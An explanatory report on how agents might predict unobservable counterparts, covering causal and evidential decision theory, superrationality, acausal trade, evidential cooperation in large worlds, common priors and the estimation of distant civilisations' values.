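# How agents predict other agents they can never observe

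## What has to be predicted, and what there is to go on

Some problems in decision theory (the study of how to choose well) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) require the chooser to predict the behaviour of an agent it will never observe. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses according to its goals, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. This report calls the unobserved agent the *counterpart*. The predictor and the counterpart cannot send each other messages or affect each other.

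Two players sit in separate rooms. An organiser hands each a card and asks them to write C or D on it. What each player earns depends on both cards, so each would like to know what the other is writing. The players have never met and never will, and neither can ask the other a question, make a promise or make a threat.

Because the universe is expanding, a signal sent from Earth today will never reach some places. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe, and puts it at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of a small patch of sky, lie beyond it. Telescopes show those galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today.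 If one of them has a civilisation now, that civilisation and humanity are in much the same position as the two players, except that no organiser has told either about the other.

### What is missing and what remains

A bank predicting whether a borrower will repay looks at past loans, asks questions, and revises its methods after a default. The player in the room has no record to look at and nobody to ask. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a similar one-round game that he sent to twenty friends in 1983, and says they had "nothing to rely on except pure reason". The players in the two rooms learn from their winnings what the other did, but only after the game is over. The two civilisations never find out, so a poor method of forecasting distant civilisations could stay in use for ever without anyone noticing its errors.

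Three resources are left. The first is general knowledge: a player in a room knows that people mostly like money, and may know how people tend to behave in experiments. The second is the predictor's own reasoning, which can serve as a model of the other agent's. The philosopher Jane Heal, in a passage that *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* discusses, compares this to testing a model aircraft to learn how a real one of the same shape will fly. The third is theories of how agents come about. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, regards evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution as the most important guides to what distant agents value.

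All three kinds of evidence get weaker as the other agent gets more distant. A model is useful for predicting an agent only if it resembles that agent in the relevant ways. A predictor has some reason to expect this resemblance with a stranger from the same town, but can only guess at it with a civilisation in another galaxy. Theories of how agents arise are also less reliable for such a civilisation, because they draw on the history of one planet.

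### Three predictions, in one direction or two

The predictor has to get three things right: whether the counterpart exists, what it prefers, and what it will choose. In the two rooms, the organiser settles the first by announcing the game and mostly settles the second by paying in money, so the main uncertainty is what the counterpart will choose. Beyond the horizon, all three are uncertain. The predictor has to multiply the probability that such a civilisation exists, the probability that it wants a given thing if it exists, and the probability that it acts in a given way if it exists and wants that thing. Its preferences are evidence about what it will do, and they also determine what would count as doing it a favour.

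Predicting another agent's choice is much harder when that agent is also making predictions. In Newcomb's Problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the prediction is one-way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a person who may take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The predictor needs a model of the person, but the person only needs to know that the predictor is reliable, not how it works.

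Prediction is mutual when each side's choice depends on its forecast of the other. Martin Gardner, the mathematics writer and one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, complained of an endless regress: if everyone does X, he should do Y, but the others will anticipate that and do Z. In a clearer example from Oesterheld, two agents each adopt the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. To apply the policy, each must first work out what the other will do, which depends on what it will do itself, so the calculation is circular. Some pairs of computer programs can resolve this circularity by simulation or proof.

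### The donation game

Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's experiment into a game with simpler numbers. Twenty participants receive the same letter and reply with C or D, without conferring. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each participant cares only about her own bank balance, and the game is played once. The organiser picked people who think alike about odd problems like this one, and explains this in the letter.

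Suppose that *k* of the other nineteen send C. Then the payoffs are these:

| | All 19 others send C | *k* others send C | All 19 others send D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player who sends C gets | $38 | $2*k* | $0 |
| A player who sends D gets | $43 | $2*k* + $5 | $5 |

D pays $5 more in every column, so game theorists say that D *dominates* C. But if all twenty players send D for this reason, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would each have got if all had sent C. This is because each C costs its sender $5 but gives the other nineteen players a total of $38.

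D is the dominant choice, which means it gives a player a better result however many of the others cooperate. A player who reasons from the payoff table therefore doesn't need to predict what the others will do. A prediction can change her choice only if that choice affects what she should expect of them. Two theories of rational choice disagree about whether she should take this connection into account.

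### Causal and evidential decision theory

*Causal decision theory* is the view that a person should judge an act only by what it causes. No player's card affects the other cards, so a causal decision theorist uses the same expected number of cooperators, *m*, for both options. She expects 2*m* dollars from C and 2*m* + 5 dollars from D, so she sends D.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that a person should judge an act by what she should expect to be true, given that she performs it. Write E[*k* | C] for the number of other cooperators she should expect if she sends C, and E[*k* | D] for the number if she sends D. The comparison becomes

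value of C = 2 × E[*k* | C]

value of D = 5 + 2 × E[*k* | D].

If the players think so much alike that they are sure to send the same letter, C is worth $38 and D is worth $5. If her choice is no evidence of theirs, she expects the same from the others whichever letter she sends, and D wins by $5, as before. Real cases fall in between, and it takes a separate calculation to find how strong the evidence must be before C is the better choice.

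The causal theorist's case is easiest to see with two players who are psychological twins, each aware that the other thinks exactly as he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that one twin's cooperating is good evidence that the other cooperates too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Whatever the other twin has done, this one does better by defecting, and causal theorists hold that a good decision aims to bring about a good outcome, not to produce evidence of one. Evidential theorists answer that twins who cooperate earn more than twins who defect, and that people who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's Problem tend to leave with a million dollars. Causal theorists reply that such set-ups happen to reward irrational people, and that this is not a reason to be irrational.

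Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers, published in 2014, in which about 30 per cent favoured taking both boxes and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory leaned especially towards both. Oesterheld himself finds the arguments against causal decision theory much stronger. Evidential decision theory is one of several alternatives. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory among the views on which a player should cooperate with a copy of herself.

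Planning ahead gives a causal decision theorist no general reason to cooperate with a civilisation in a distant galaxy, because that civilisation inherits nothing from resolutions made on Earth. She does have an ordinary causal reason to bind herself now to cooperate if she learns that someone will copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow, since the copies will inherit her resolution. Oesterheld points out that this works only when the copying still lies in the future.

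Because of this dispute, a predictor also has to find out which decision theory its counterpart follows, as well as how clever it is and what it wants. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in cases like these, since he will not return the favour, whereas two evidential decision theorists can cooperate if they think it likely that they will reach the same decision.

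In evidential reasoning, a player's ignorance of what the others will do can strengthen the case for cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predicting the replies, who tells a player on her way to post a C that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. She can then learn hardly anything more about their choices from her own, so she loses her reason to choose C. People on Earth usually have a good deal of such information about one another, which is one reason Oesterheld expects this kind of cooperation to matter little here and looks for it among agents who know nothing of each other.

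### Superrationality, acausal trade and ECL

*Superrationality* is Hofstadter's idea that similar reasoners should each choose as if choosing for all of them, because they will reach the same answer. The "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", not to extraordinary intelligence. In the donation game it leads to C, although most of the friends who played Hofstadter's own version defected.

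In *acausal trade*, agents who cannot interact benefit each other by relying on predictions of each other. Fox (2012), in the wiki article *Acausal Trade*, gives a toy example in which time is the most useful resource for one agent's goals and space is the most useful for the other's. Either agent may find itself with plenty of the resource the other needs and little of its own. An agent that needs time but has only space can do little for its own goals but a lot for the other's, so both gain if each follows a policy of serving the other's goals in that situation. Neither can rely on reputation, retaliation or a court to enforce the arrangement. The agents need models of each other but, unlike superrational players, they need not be similar. Oesterheld treats superrationality as the special case in which the agents are similar enough to predict each other without such models.

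*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is a proposal to benefit the values of similar reasoners elsewhere in a very large universe, because doing so is evidence that they do the same. Oesterheld introduced it as multiverse-wide superrationality. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or 100 units to the goals of distant agents who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world full of both art and misery, where they could do much more to reduce suffering than to add art. If the two think alike, her choice to help is evidence that the other agent helps too, and both get more of what they value.

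ECL requires so many agents beyond our reach that some of them reason as humans do. Oesterheld collects several reasons to believe they exist. The most modest is that space may be infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark in 2003 called the simplest and most popular model of the universe. Others are eternal inflation, a theory on which there are many universes with different physical constants, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10 and 50 per cent of physicists accepted in some tentative polls. These are all inferences from theory, and nobody can observe the other agents to check. Oesterheld adds a prudential argument that someone who gives the large universe only a 50 per cent chance should still act mainly as if it were real, because her choice would then be linked to many more choices. The argument fails for someone who cares about average welfare, since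 she may have more influence on the average in a small universe. Another objection is that the same reasoning would favour acting on a one-in-a-thousand chance if the universe in question were big enough.

Treutlein puts the three predictions into one formula. A *type* is a full description of a possible agent: its preferences, beliefs and situation. For an agent of type *t*, what everyone else contributes is worth

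(*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*α*(*t′*)),

where the sum runs over all types *t′*. The number of agents is *n*, and *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the probability, in the eyes of an agent of type *t*, that any given other agent is of type *t′*. What agents of type *t′* do is *α*(*t′*), and *u* measures how much that is worth to type *t*. The formula assumes that contributions from different places simply add up, which again excludes people who care about averages. When *n* is very large, this sum swamps whatever the agent achieves for itself at home, so nearly everything rides on quantities that it cannot observe.

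### Routes to a prediction

Fox lists four ways in which an agent might predict a counterpart, once it has concluded that one may exist:

- It knows or guesses how the counterpart's mind works, down to the source code if the counterpart is a program.
- It knows that the two minds are alike, so that its own thinking roughly reproduces the other's.
- It simulates the counterpart, or works out its behaviour by analysis.
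- It knows only that the counterpart is very good at pursuing a certain goal, and asks what the best way of pursuing that goal would be.

The last of these needs the least information about the counterpart because it relies instead on the assumptions that there is a single best policy, that the counterpart has found it, and that the predictor can find it too.

Every route requires some view of which agents may exist and what they want, so the following sections start there. They then cover two forms of shared reasoning, likeness of mind and the appeal to the best policy, before turning to a problem missing from Fox's list, which is how two agents can settle on the same option when several are equally reasonable. The remaining sections cover source code and simulation, how strong the evidence from one's own choice is, and how to check forecasts whose outcomes nobody will see.

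## Working out which agents may exist

Someone who knows nothing about a particular agent may still know something about the population it comes from. A car insurer, for example, prices a new customer's policy using accident rates among drivers of the same age and town. Nobody has such data on civilisations, so a predictor has to construct the population from theory. She has to decide which agents to include, how much weight to give them, and which are relevant to her problem.

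### Harsanyi's types

Game theorists already had a method for dealing with unknown opponents, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968. It applies to games of *incomplete information*, in which the players don't know one another's preferences or options. If the organiser of the two-room game doesn't say what the second player earns from each pair of cards, the first player has to form her own belief about his earnings. His choice depends on what he believes about her earnings, so she also needs a belief about his beliefs, then about his beliefs about her beliefs, and so on without end.

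Harsanyi ended the series by combining a player's preferences and beliefs into a type. He treated the game as if a dealer first dealt each player a card showing her type, from a deck whose contents everyone knows. Each player sees only her own card, but because she knows the deck, she can work out how likely the other player is to hold each card and what he would believe about hers if he held it. Beliefs at every level follow from the deck in this way.

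The *prior over agents* gives the probabilities of the possible types before anyone learns anything about a particular counterpart. Players with the same prior can still end up with different beliefs, because each learns her own type. Suppose both players are type 1 with probability 3/8, both are type 2 with probability 3/8, and there is one of each with probability 1/4. Each player then has a 1/2 chance of being type 1. A player who learns that she is type 1 should believe the other is also type 1 with probability 3/8 ÷ 1/2, or 75 per cent. A player who learns that she is type 2 should give the other a 25 per cent chance of being type 1.

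### Treutlein's model of ECL

Treutlein adapts Harsanyi's method to ECL. Each player is a region of the universe that is cut off from all the others and contains a civilisation able to engage in ECL. The civilisation's type consists of its values and what it can do for the values of every other type. The players all know how many regions there are, which types are possible, what each type wants, and how probable each combination of types is. They also all know that they all know this, and so on, which makes it common knowledge. A civilisation doesn't know which types the others have.

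Treutlein sees no use in distinguishing the regions and assumes that any type might occupy any of them. The beliefs of a civilisation of type *t* about the others then consist of the probabilities *p*(*t′* | *t*) in the formula given earlier. If there are three regions, each independently assigned one of two equally likely types, a type 1 civilisation expects one of the other two to be type 1. Counting itself, it expects two civilisations of type 1 and one of type 2. A type 2 civilisation expects two of type 2 and one of type 1, so each expects its own type to be in the majority.

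This effect vanishes when there are billions of regions, but correlation between types remains. If a civilisation's values are evidence that others share them, each civilisation expects to find more of its own type and fewer partners with different values. In the extreme case, it is certain that everyone shares its values, so it has nobody to trade with.

Treutlein calculates each civilisation's prospects after it has learned its own type. In his 2017 writing on acausal trade, Armstrong sets aside the alternative, that an agent should choose as if it did not yet know who it would be, because the agent would then have to serve goals it might have had, even if nobody with those goals ever did anything for it.

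The players in this model know far more than anyone on Earth. Treutlein also assumes a finite number of agents, but grants that if the universe is large enough for ECL, it is most likely infinite. Real agents' values also probably vary by degree rather than falling into a few types.

### Which agents to count

The most detailed discussion of what to count is in Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). Bostrom imagines people who are about to build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, but haven't worked out how to give it good values. As a fallback, he proposes making the AI follow the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere, in the hope that some have values close to human ones.

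In one version, the AI searches its own model of the world for such minds. It then estimates what program each would ask it to run if they received a message describing its situation. Nobody sends a message, and the AI acts only on its beliefs about the replies. Bostrom says the builders would first need code that recognises a superintelligent agent inside a world model that doesn't exist yet, and a way to specify what that agent would do in a situation it never faces.

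In a later version he uses acausal trade. The builders give the AI a wish for a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file, to exist in places it can't reach. Alien AIs could make the file for almost nothing, and in return they would gain some influence over what the AI does at home. Leaving aside a tiny extra term, and assuming that *U*₁ is not negative, the AI maximises

*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + γ*U*₂).

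Here *U*₁ is its main goal, *U*₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that goes up as more cookies exist, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. The builders have to define *U*₂ as a fraction of something, and Bostrom finds a fault in each candidate:

- **The fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie.** A Hubble volume is a region roughly the size of the observable universe. If only one in 10²⁰⁰ of them contains a superintelligence, all the superintelligences together can raise *U*₂ by no more than 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the AI will ignore them.
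- **The fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie.** An alien AI could then gain influence by making copies of itself, and rival AIs might waste as much on copying as the influence is worth.
- **The fraction of independently originating superintelligences that make a cookie.** Copies no longer count, but an AI could still gain by preventing others from arising. Bostrom suggests also leaving out every AI that the builders' own AI could have affected.

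That last restriction leaves only counterparts in the sense used here. Having too many counterparts would also be a problem, because each one's share of influence would be worth less than a cookie. Bostrom therefore considers counting only the nearest *N*, where nearness could include similarity as well as distance.

Bostrom illustrates how much humanity might gain from a little goodwill with an AI that controls 10¹¹ galaxies and whose main goal is worthless, such as making paperclips. With γ at 0.1, he says, it would give up 10⁹ galaxies to raise *U*₂ by one percentage point. Suppose the alien AIs capture only 1 per cent of what it gives up, only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1 per cent of the influence within that group. Humanity would still get a thousand galaxies. His formula seems to give only a hundred, because raising *U*₂ by one percentage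 point multiplies *U* by 1.001, which is worth 10⁸ galaxies if the AI values galaxies in proportion to their number. The 1 per cent figures are illustrations, and Bostrom has no data on how many alien minds are friendly.

A human forecaster must also choose what to count. If she counts civilisations, one that fills a galaxy counts the same as one that never left its planet. Counting individual decision-makers instead may give the larger civilisation billions of times more weight, although its members may all make the same decision for the same reasons.

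### How much weight each type gets

Counting agents leaves out differences in how much they can do. Treutlein's formula multiplies a type's probability by the benefit each of its members provides, so a type that is a tenth as probable as another, but whose members are each ten times as helpful, gets the same weight.

An agent's resources are a rough guide to how much it can help others. A comment on the online essay *Acausal normalcy* suggests that a cooperator consider how both resources and values are distributed across the universe, and where its own position gives it an advantage. But a rich civilisation can't directly help a predictor if it can't make anything she values. It may still help indirectly, since Treutlein allows for trade in a circle, where the first type helps the second, the second helps the third and the third helps the first. Such arrangements increase the possible gains,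 but they can also include members who help nobody.

### Conditioning on agents that think about unseen agents

Most agents may never give a thought to anyone beyond their horizon. They may be common and powerful, but their behaviour doesn't depend on any reasoning that the predictor could share or anticipate, and they will not return a favour to someone they have never considered. She therefore needs the distribution of types among agents that do think about such things. If *p*(*t*) is a type's share of all agents and *r*(*t*) is the chance that one of its members reasons about unseen agents, its share of the reasoners is

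*p*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) ÷ Σ *p*(*t′*) × *r*(*t′*).

Suppose that types A, B and C make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all agents, and that their chances of reasoning about unseen agents are 1, 10 and 50 per cent. Out of every thousand agents, 6 are reasoners of type A, 30 are reasoners of type B and 50 are reasoners of type C. That makes 86 reasoners, and the rarest type supplies more than half of them. If members of the three types can also give the predictor 20 units, 2 units and 1 unit of what she values, the order changes again:

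| Type | Share of all agents | Chance of reasoning about unseen agents | Share of reasoners | Help each can give | Share of expected help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 7% | 20 | 52% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 35% | 2 | 26% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 58% | 1 | 22% |

The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show how much a prior over all agents can differ from the one a predictor needs. Someone who skipped the conditioning would think A supplied about 94 per cent of the help.

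Treutlein gets the same result by dividing each type into cooperators, who follow the same decision procedure, and everyone else, whose choices are independent of theirs. Each type's weight then falls in proportion to its share of non-cooperators. If the number of agents is huge, losing 91 per cent of them hardly matters, because the remaining 9 per cent are still a vast number. But the change in the proportions of types does matter, because a civilisation might be confident that others of its own type reason as it does and doubt whether other types do. That would leave it with few partners whose values differ from its own.

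An agent that selects partners by a shared trait may find no partners, or may fail to exclude those without the trait. Bostrom considers defining the cookie as a data file of the human genome, so that only AIs from human-like civilisations would know what to make. In a small universe, no other civilisation has human DNA, so no other AI can make the file. A universe large enough to contain other civilisations with human DNA would also contain civilisations with nearly every other plausible genome, each with an AI that wants a file of its own civilisation's genome. An alien AI could then make almost any genome file and expect some AI somewhere to want it, so defining the cookie this way would no longer restrict partners to human-like ones.

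### Why both sides need roughly the same distribution

Suppose that the table above is correct, but a type B civilisation has drawn up a different one in which the predictor's type makes up only 0.001 per cent of reasoners. That civilisation has almost no reason to take the predictor's values into account, however common she thinks type B is. She and the civilisation each need the other's table to predict what the other will do. If neither knows the other's table, each needs a probability distribution over the tables the other might have, and the endless series of beliefs about beliefs returns.

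Harsanyi's known deck prevents this, and Treutlein keeps the deck by assuming a *common prior*, which means that all agents start with the same probabilities and each updates them on what it has learned. Treutlein calls this assumption a good starting point and is unsure how much of ECL would still hold without it. Different priors might only reduce the gains from trade, or the analysis might not work at all.

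The usual argument for common priors is that differences in belief should come from differences in information, so two rational agents with exactly the same evidence would have no reason to assign different probabilities. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal. For example, two weather forecasters with the same prior can't keep giving rain chances of 70 and 40 per cent once both figures are common knowledge between them. The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* treats whether rational people can disagree as depending mainly on this assumption, since disagreement that is easy with different priors is hard to sustain with a common one.

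Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to two civilisations in different galaxies, because neither ever learns the other's probabilities. To agree, they would have to start with the same prior.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the standard foundation for both, utilities and probabilities are inferred in the same way, from each person's own preferences. A defender of common priors can answer that probabilities, unlike tastes, are about facts. That answer is most convincing where evidence accumulates, because people with different priors then tend to converge. Agents never get evidence about a particular counterpart they can't observe, so any initial differences in their priors remain.

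Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that it is unclear what a prior is supposed to be. He is responding to Aumann's later claim that equilibrium in games follows from a Bayesian view of the world, and he considers two readings of the model behind that claim. On the first reading, the model only describes what the players now believe about the world and about one another, so the stage before they learned anything is meaningless, and so is the claim that they agreed at that stage. On the second, the earlier stage is real, but Gul calls this view distinctively non-Bayesian and says that the common prior is still a problem. His objection applies very well to unseen civilisations, because there was never a time when humanity and a civilisation in another galaxy both existed but had yet to find out which of them was which.

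Other theorists have tried to make sense of the assumption without an earlier stage. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) starts from what the agents believe now about the world and each other. This line of work led to a test. Roughly, a common prior exists unless it could be common knowledge that the agents expect different values for some quantity, so that they could bet on it and each expect to win. Two people can in principle look for such a bet by talking, but two counterparts can't talk to each other.

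*Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman 1995) shows that assuming only that a common prior exists rules out very little. It considers finite models whose players have different priors but agree on which possibilities have a probability above zero. For any such model and any number of levels, say ten, another model with a common prior has the same beliefs about the world, the same beliefs about those beliefs, and so on up to the tenth level. Someone who reasons only ten levels deep could never tell the two models apart. So a predictor who knows only that she and her counterpart share a prior can infer almost nothing about what her counterpart believes. She also needs to know what that prior is, and an argument that rational agents share a prior doesn't show that any of them knows what it is.

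Agents can still make some predictions about one another without assuming a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* credits Morris with helping to refute the claim that "anything can happen" once priors differ. Instead of dropping the assumption, Treutlein suggests weakening it, so that everyone thinks the prior is very probably correct, thinks it very probable that everyone else does too, and so on. Cyril Hédoin, in a working paper presented in 2016, explains common priors by symmetric reasoning, in which each player expects the others to reason from the situation as he does. This account suits civilisations with no shared past better than Harsanyi's deck does. Two such civilisations might arrive at similar lists of types by studying physics and thinking about how intelligent life develops, although each would have studied only the life it could see.

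### The double decrease

Doubt about whether a trading partner exists reduces trade in two ways. The partner may not exist to deliver anything, and if it does exist, it has the same doubt about the other agent and so delivers less. Armstrong called this the "double decrease" in 2017 and illustrated it with just two agents.

Either agent can raise the other's utility by *x* by lowering its own by *x*²/2, so each further unit given takes more from the giver than the last. If both are sure to exist, the best symmetrical arrangement is for each to give 1 unit. Each loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2. If each instead assigns probability *q* to the other's existence, giving more is worthwhile only while the giver loses less than *q* per extra unit. Each therefore gives *q*, loses *q*²/2 and expects to receive *q* × *q*, for an expected net gain of *q*²/2.

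| Probability that the other exists | Each gives | Cost | Expected receipts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

At 10 per cent, the gain is a hundredth of what it was under certainty. Cutting back is still the right response, because two agents who kept giving a full unit at even odds would each give up 0.5 to receive an expected 0.5, and at lower odds both would expect a loss. Doubt about a partner's values, or about whether it will keep its side of the deal, reduces trade in the same way.

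Having many possible partners doesn't fully make up for doubt about whether each one exists. In Armstrong's model, when what an agent gives up to help each partner is counted separately, one certain partner is worth 0.5. With a hundred possible partners that each have a 1 per cent chance of existing, the expected number of partners is also one, but together they are worth 100 × 0.01²/2, or 0.005.

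In this model, different priors can also prevent an exchange. Suppose a confident agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other exists, while a sceptical one thinks the chance is only 10 per cent. If each gives 0.8 units, each loses 0.32 by doing so. The confident agent expects 0.64 in return, but the sceptic expects only 0.08, so it won't take part. The sceptic gains from an equal exchange only if each gives less than 0.2. The confident agent can't argue with the sceptic and has to guess how sceptical it is.

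How severe the double decrease is depends on how quickly the returns to helping diminish. Treutlein reproduces it with two equally common types in a very large population, where the doubt concerns what share of the others belong to the other type. In one version utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, and in another with their logarithm. The logarithm flattens out much faster, so the last resources that an agent spends on its own values bring it very little, and swapping them for help elsewhere is a better bargain. Treutlein's formulas give the following gains over each type simply pursuing its own values, with the logarithmic version assuming a billion units of resources:

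| Share of others thought to be of the other type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

A civilisation that thinks nine in ten others share its values has almost no reason to trade in the square-root version, but it still has a fair amount to gain in the logarithmic version. A predictor therefore needs to know how fast returns diminish for distant agents as well as how common those agents are.

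### How a bad list shows itself

A predictor can test a list of types by changing it and seeing whether her conclusions change. Suppose she favours the type that offers her the most expected help. In the table of three types, that is A, with 52 per cent of the total. She then adds a type D that makes up 1 per cent of all agents, reducing the other types in proportion. D agents are machines built to trade with unseen agents, so all of them reason about such agents, and each can give her 100 units. D makes up only about 10 per cent of reasoners but supplies 81 per cent of the expected help, so her policy now depends on a type she could easily have left off the list.

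Reweighting an existing type can have a similar effect. If the chance that a type A agent reasons about unseen agents goes from 1 to 5 per cent, A's share of reasoners rises from 7 to 27 per cent, and its share of the expected help from 52 to 85 per cent. Few people could say confidently whether 1 or 5 per cent is closer to the truth.

Weighting by stakes makes this instability worse, because it lets very improbable types dominate. Bostrom describes an AI that values things exponentially more the earlier they exist, including things in the past. Even a tiny chance of dealing with partners from extremely early in the universe's history would outweigh everything else, so the AI's behaviour would depend on its least plausible beliefs.

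A predictor can also test whether her results depend on how she divides agents into types. Suppose she gives types A, B and C equal weight, then splits C into two subtypes that want and do exactly the same things. If she now weights all four types equally, C's share rises from a third to a half. Treutlein reports that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten avoided this in bargaining problems by weighting each type by its prior probability, so that splitting a type doesn't change its total weight. Very fine divisions can also undermine Treutlein's conclusion that an agent's own contribution hardly matters, because that conclusion relies on there being many agents of each type. If there are as many types as agents, each with its own values, the situation may be more like a game with only a few players.

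Because a prior may leave out something important, Bostrom suggests mixing several priors together so that no serious possibility gets a probability of zero. This gives the likelier possibilities somewhat less weight. He thinks that would be acceptable for a superintelligence because it would gather enough data to correct the weights. A predictor of unseen agents gets no such data about her counterpart, so she has to rely on the weights she chose.

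## Estimating what unseen agents want

To do a distant agent a favour, a predictor needs some idea of what it wants. Treutlein's model assumes that every civilisation knows what each type values. In the third chapter of his 2017 paper, Oesterheld suggests two ways to find out. The first is to study the agents on Earth, which means humans in general and especially the few who accept superrational reasoning. The second is to model the processes that give agents their values, mainly biological evolution, cultural evolution and the making of artificial minds. In the abstract, he claims only that these methods give "at least weak evidence" about what distant cooperators value.

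### Which preferences matter

People often want one thing for their own surroundings and another for places far away. For example, Oesterheld expects that many supporters of legal cannabis would still be uneasy if a daughter or close friend smoked it regularly. An agent's *far values* are its preferences about what happens in places and times remote from it. Earth is remote from any counterpart, so only the counterpart's far values apply to what happens here. A predictor therefore doesn't need to know how the counterpart's members want their friends to behave.

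Almost nobody has studied how people care about alien civilisations. Oesterheld therefore uses *construal level theory*, the theory that people think about near things concretely and distant things abstractly. According to the psychologists Trope and Liberman, distance can be spatial, temporal, social or a matter of likelihood, and each kind affects thinking in much the same way. If so, people's feelings about the distant future are some evidence of how they would feel about a distant galaxy. Abstract thinking also focuses on the central features of a situation, so people's values about distant things should contain fewer small details for a predictor to get wrong. Other species may also think both concretely and abstractly, since planning ahead, making tools and living in large groups all require abstract thought, and a species probably can't build a civilisation without doing these things.

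Oesterheld counts only the far values that guide an agent's actions. A reader may badly want a novel to end happily without ever thinking of lobbying the author, and a procrastinator may wish to exercise but never do it. A predictor can ignore such wishes because if she serves only the preferences that others act on, that is evidence that they serve only the preferences she acts on. She uses those same preferences to decide whether to cooperate. This holds whether or not the preferences are moral.

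Some values guide an agent's actions but cannot be served from a distance. An agent that cares only about avoiding wrongdoing itself gains nothing from a better world elsewhere. This excludes fewer people than it might seem to, because many who reject consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, still care about results. In the 2014 survey of philosophers that also asked about Newcomb's Problem, 23.6 per cent called themselves consequentialists and 44.1 per cent favoured an ethics of duty or of virtue, but 68.2 per cent would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one.

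Oesterheld also invents agents who care about outcomes but whom a predictor can't help:

- The Namuhs care only about other Namuhs, who can't exist under the physical laws in our part of the universe.
- A civilisation of brilliant mathematicians wants only new and interesting theorems, and will probably find for itself anything that humans could prove.
- A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each have a hundred tons of steel. Every ton that one of them spends on the other's goal is a ton lost to their own, so they could know each other's values perfectly and still have nothing to trade.

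### Studying the agents on Earth

Humans are the only civilisation-building agents we can observe and question, and psychologists have classified their values in several ways. The moral foundations theory of Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, for example, divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt and his colleagues found that social conservatives tend to embrace all five, while liberals focus on care and fairness. Oesterheld also cites work by Napier and Luguri, who found that thinking abstractly weakens people's preferences for loyalty, authority and sanctity. This suggests that human "far values", the values people hold when thinking abstractly, lean towards care and fairness.

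All of this evidence comes from one species. A value that every human culture shares might follow from intelligence itself, or it might be an accident of descent from apes that lived in groups, and surveys of humans cannot distinguish between these explanations.

There are also too few people who actively reason superrationally to give a representative sample, so Oesterheld looks at groups that might be sympathetic to the idea. Philosophers are little help, because the strongest correlations he found in the same 2014 survey between a philosopher's answer to Newcomb's Problem and her other views were only about 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with answers to the trolley problem was too weak for him to report.

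Members of the online forum LessWrong are more promising, because in its 2012 and 2013 surveys about ten times as many said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem as said they would take two. They are also overwhelmingly liberal and show more concern for animals than most people in Western industrialised countries. But they may have picked up their decision theory and their ethics from the same essays and friends, in which case the two might go together only on this forum.

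The first people to take up an idea also tend to be unusual. Oesterheld compares them to the computer users of 1970, who needed rare technical skills and had little in common with today's users. If superrationality became popular, its average supporter might be much more like the average person than current supporters are. It may already be popular in civilisations older than ours.

### What people want of a future society

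Oesterheld's main evidence about human far values comes from Bain, Hornsey and colleagues. Their *Collective futures* (2013) reports eight studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined society in 2050 after some change. The change was climate change mitigation in the first study, less strict abortion laws in the second, marijuana legalization in the third, and a religious group gaining power in the other five. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems, such as crime, its development, such as education and technology, and its people's character and values. The researchers then compared these ratings with the participants' willingness to support the change now.

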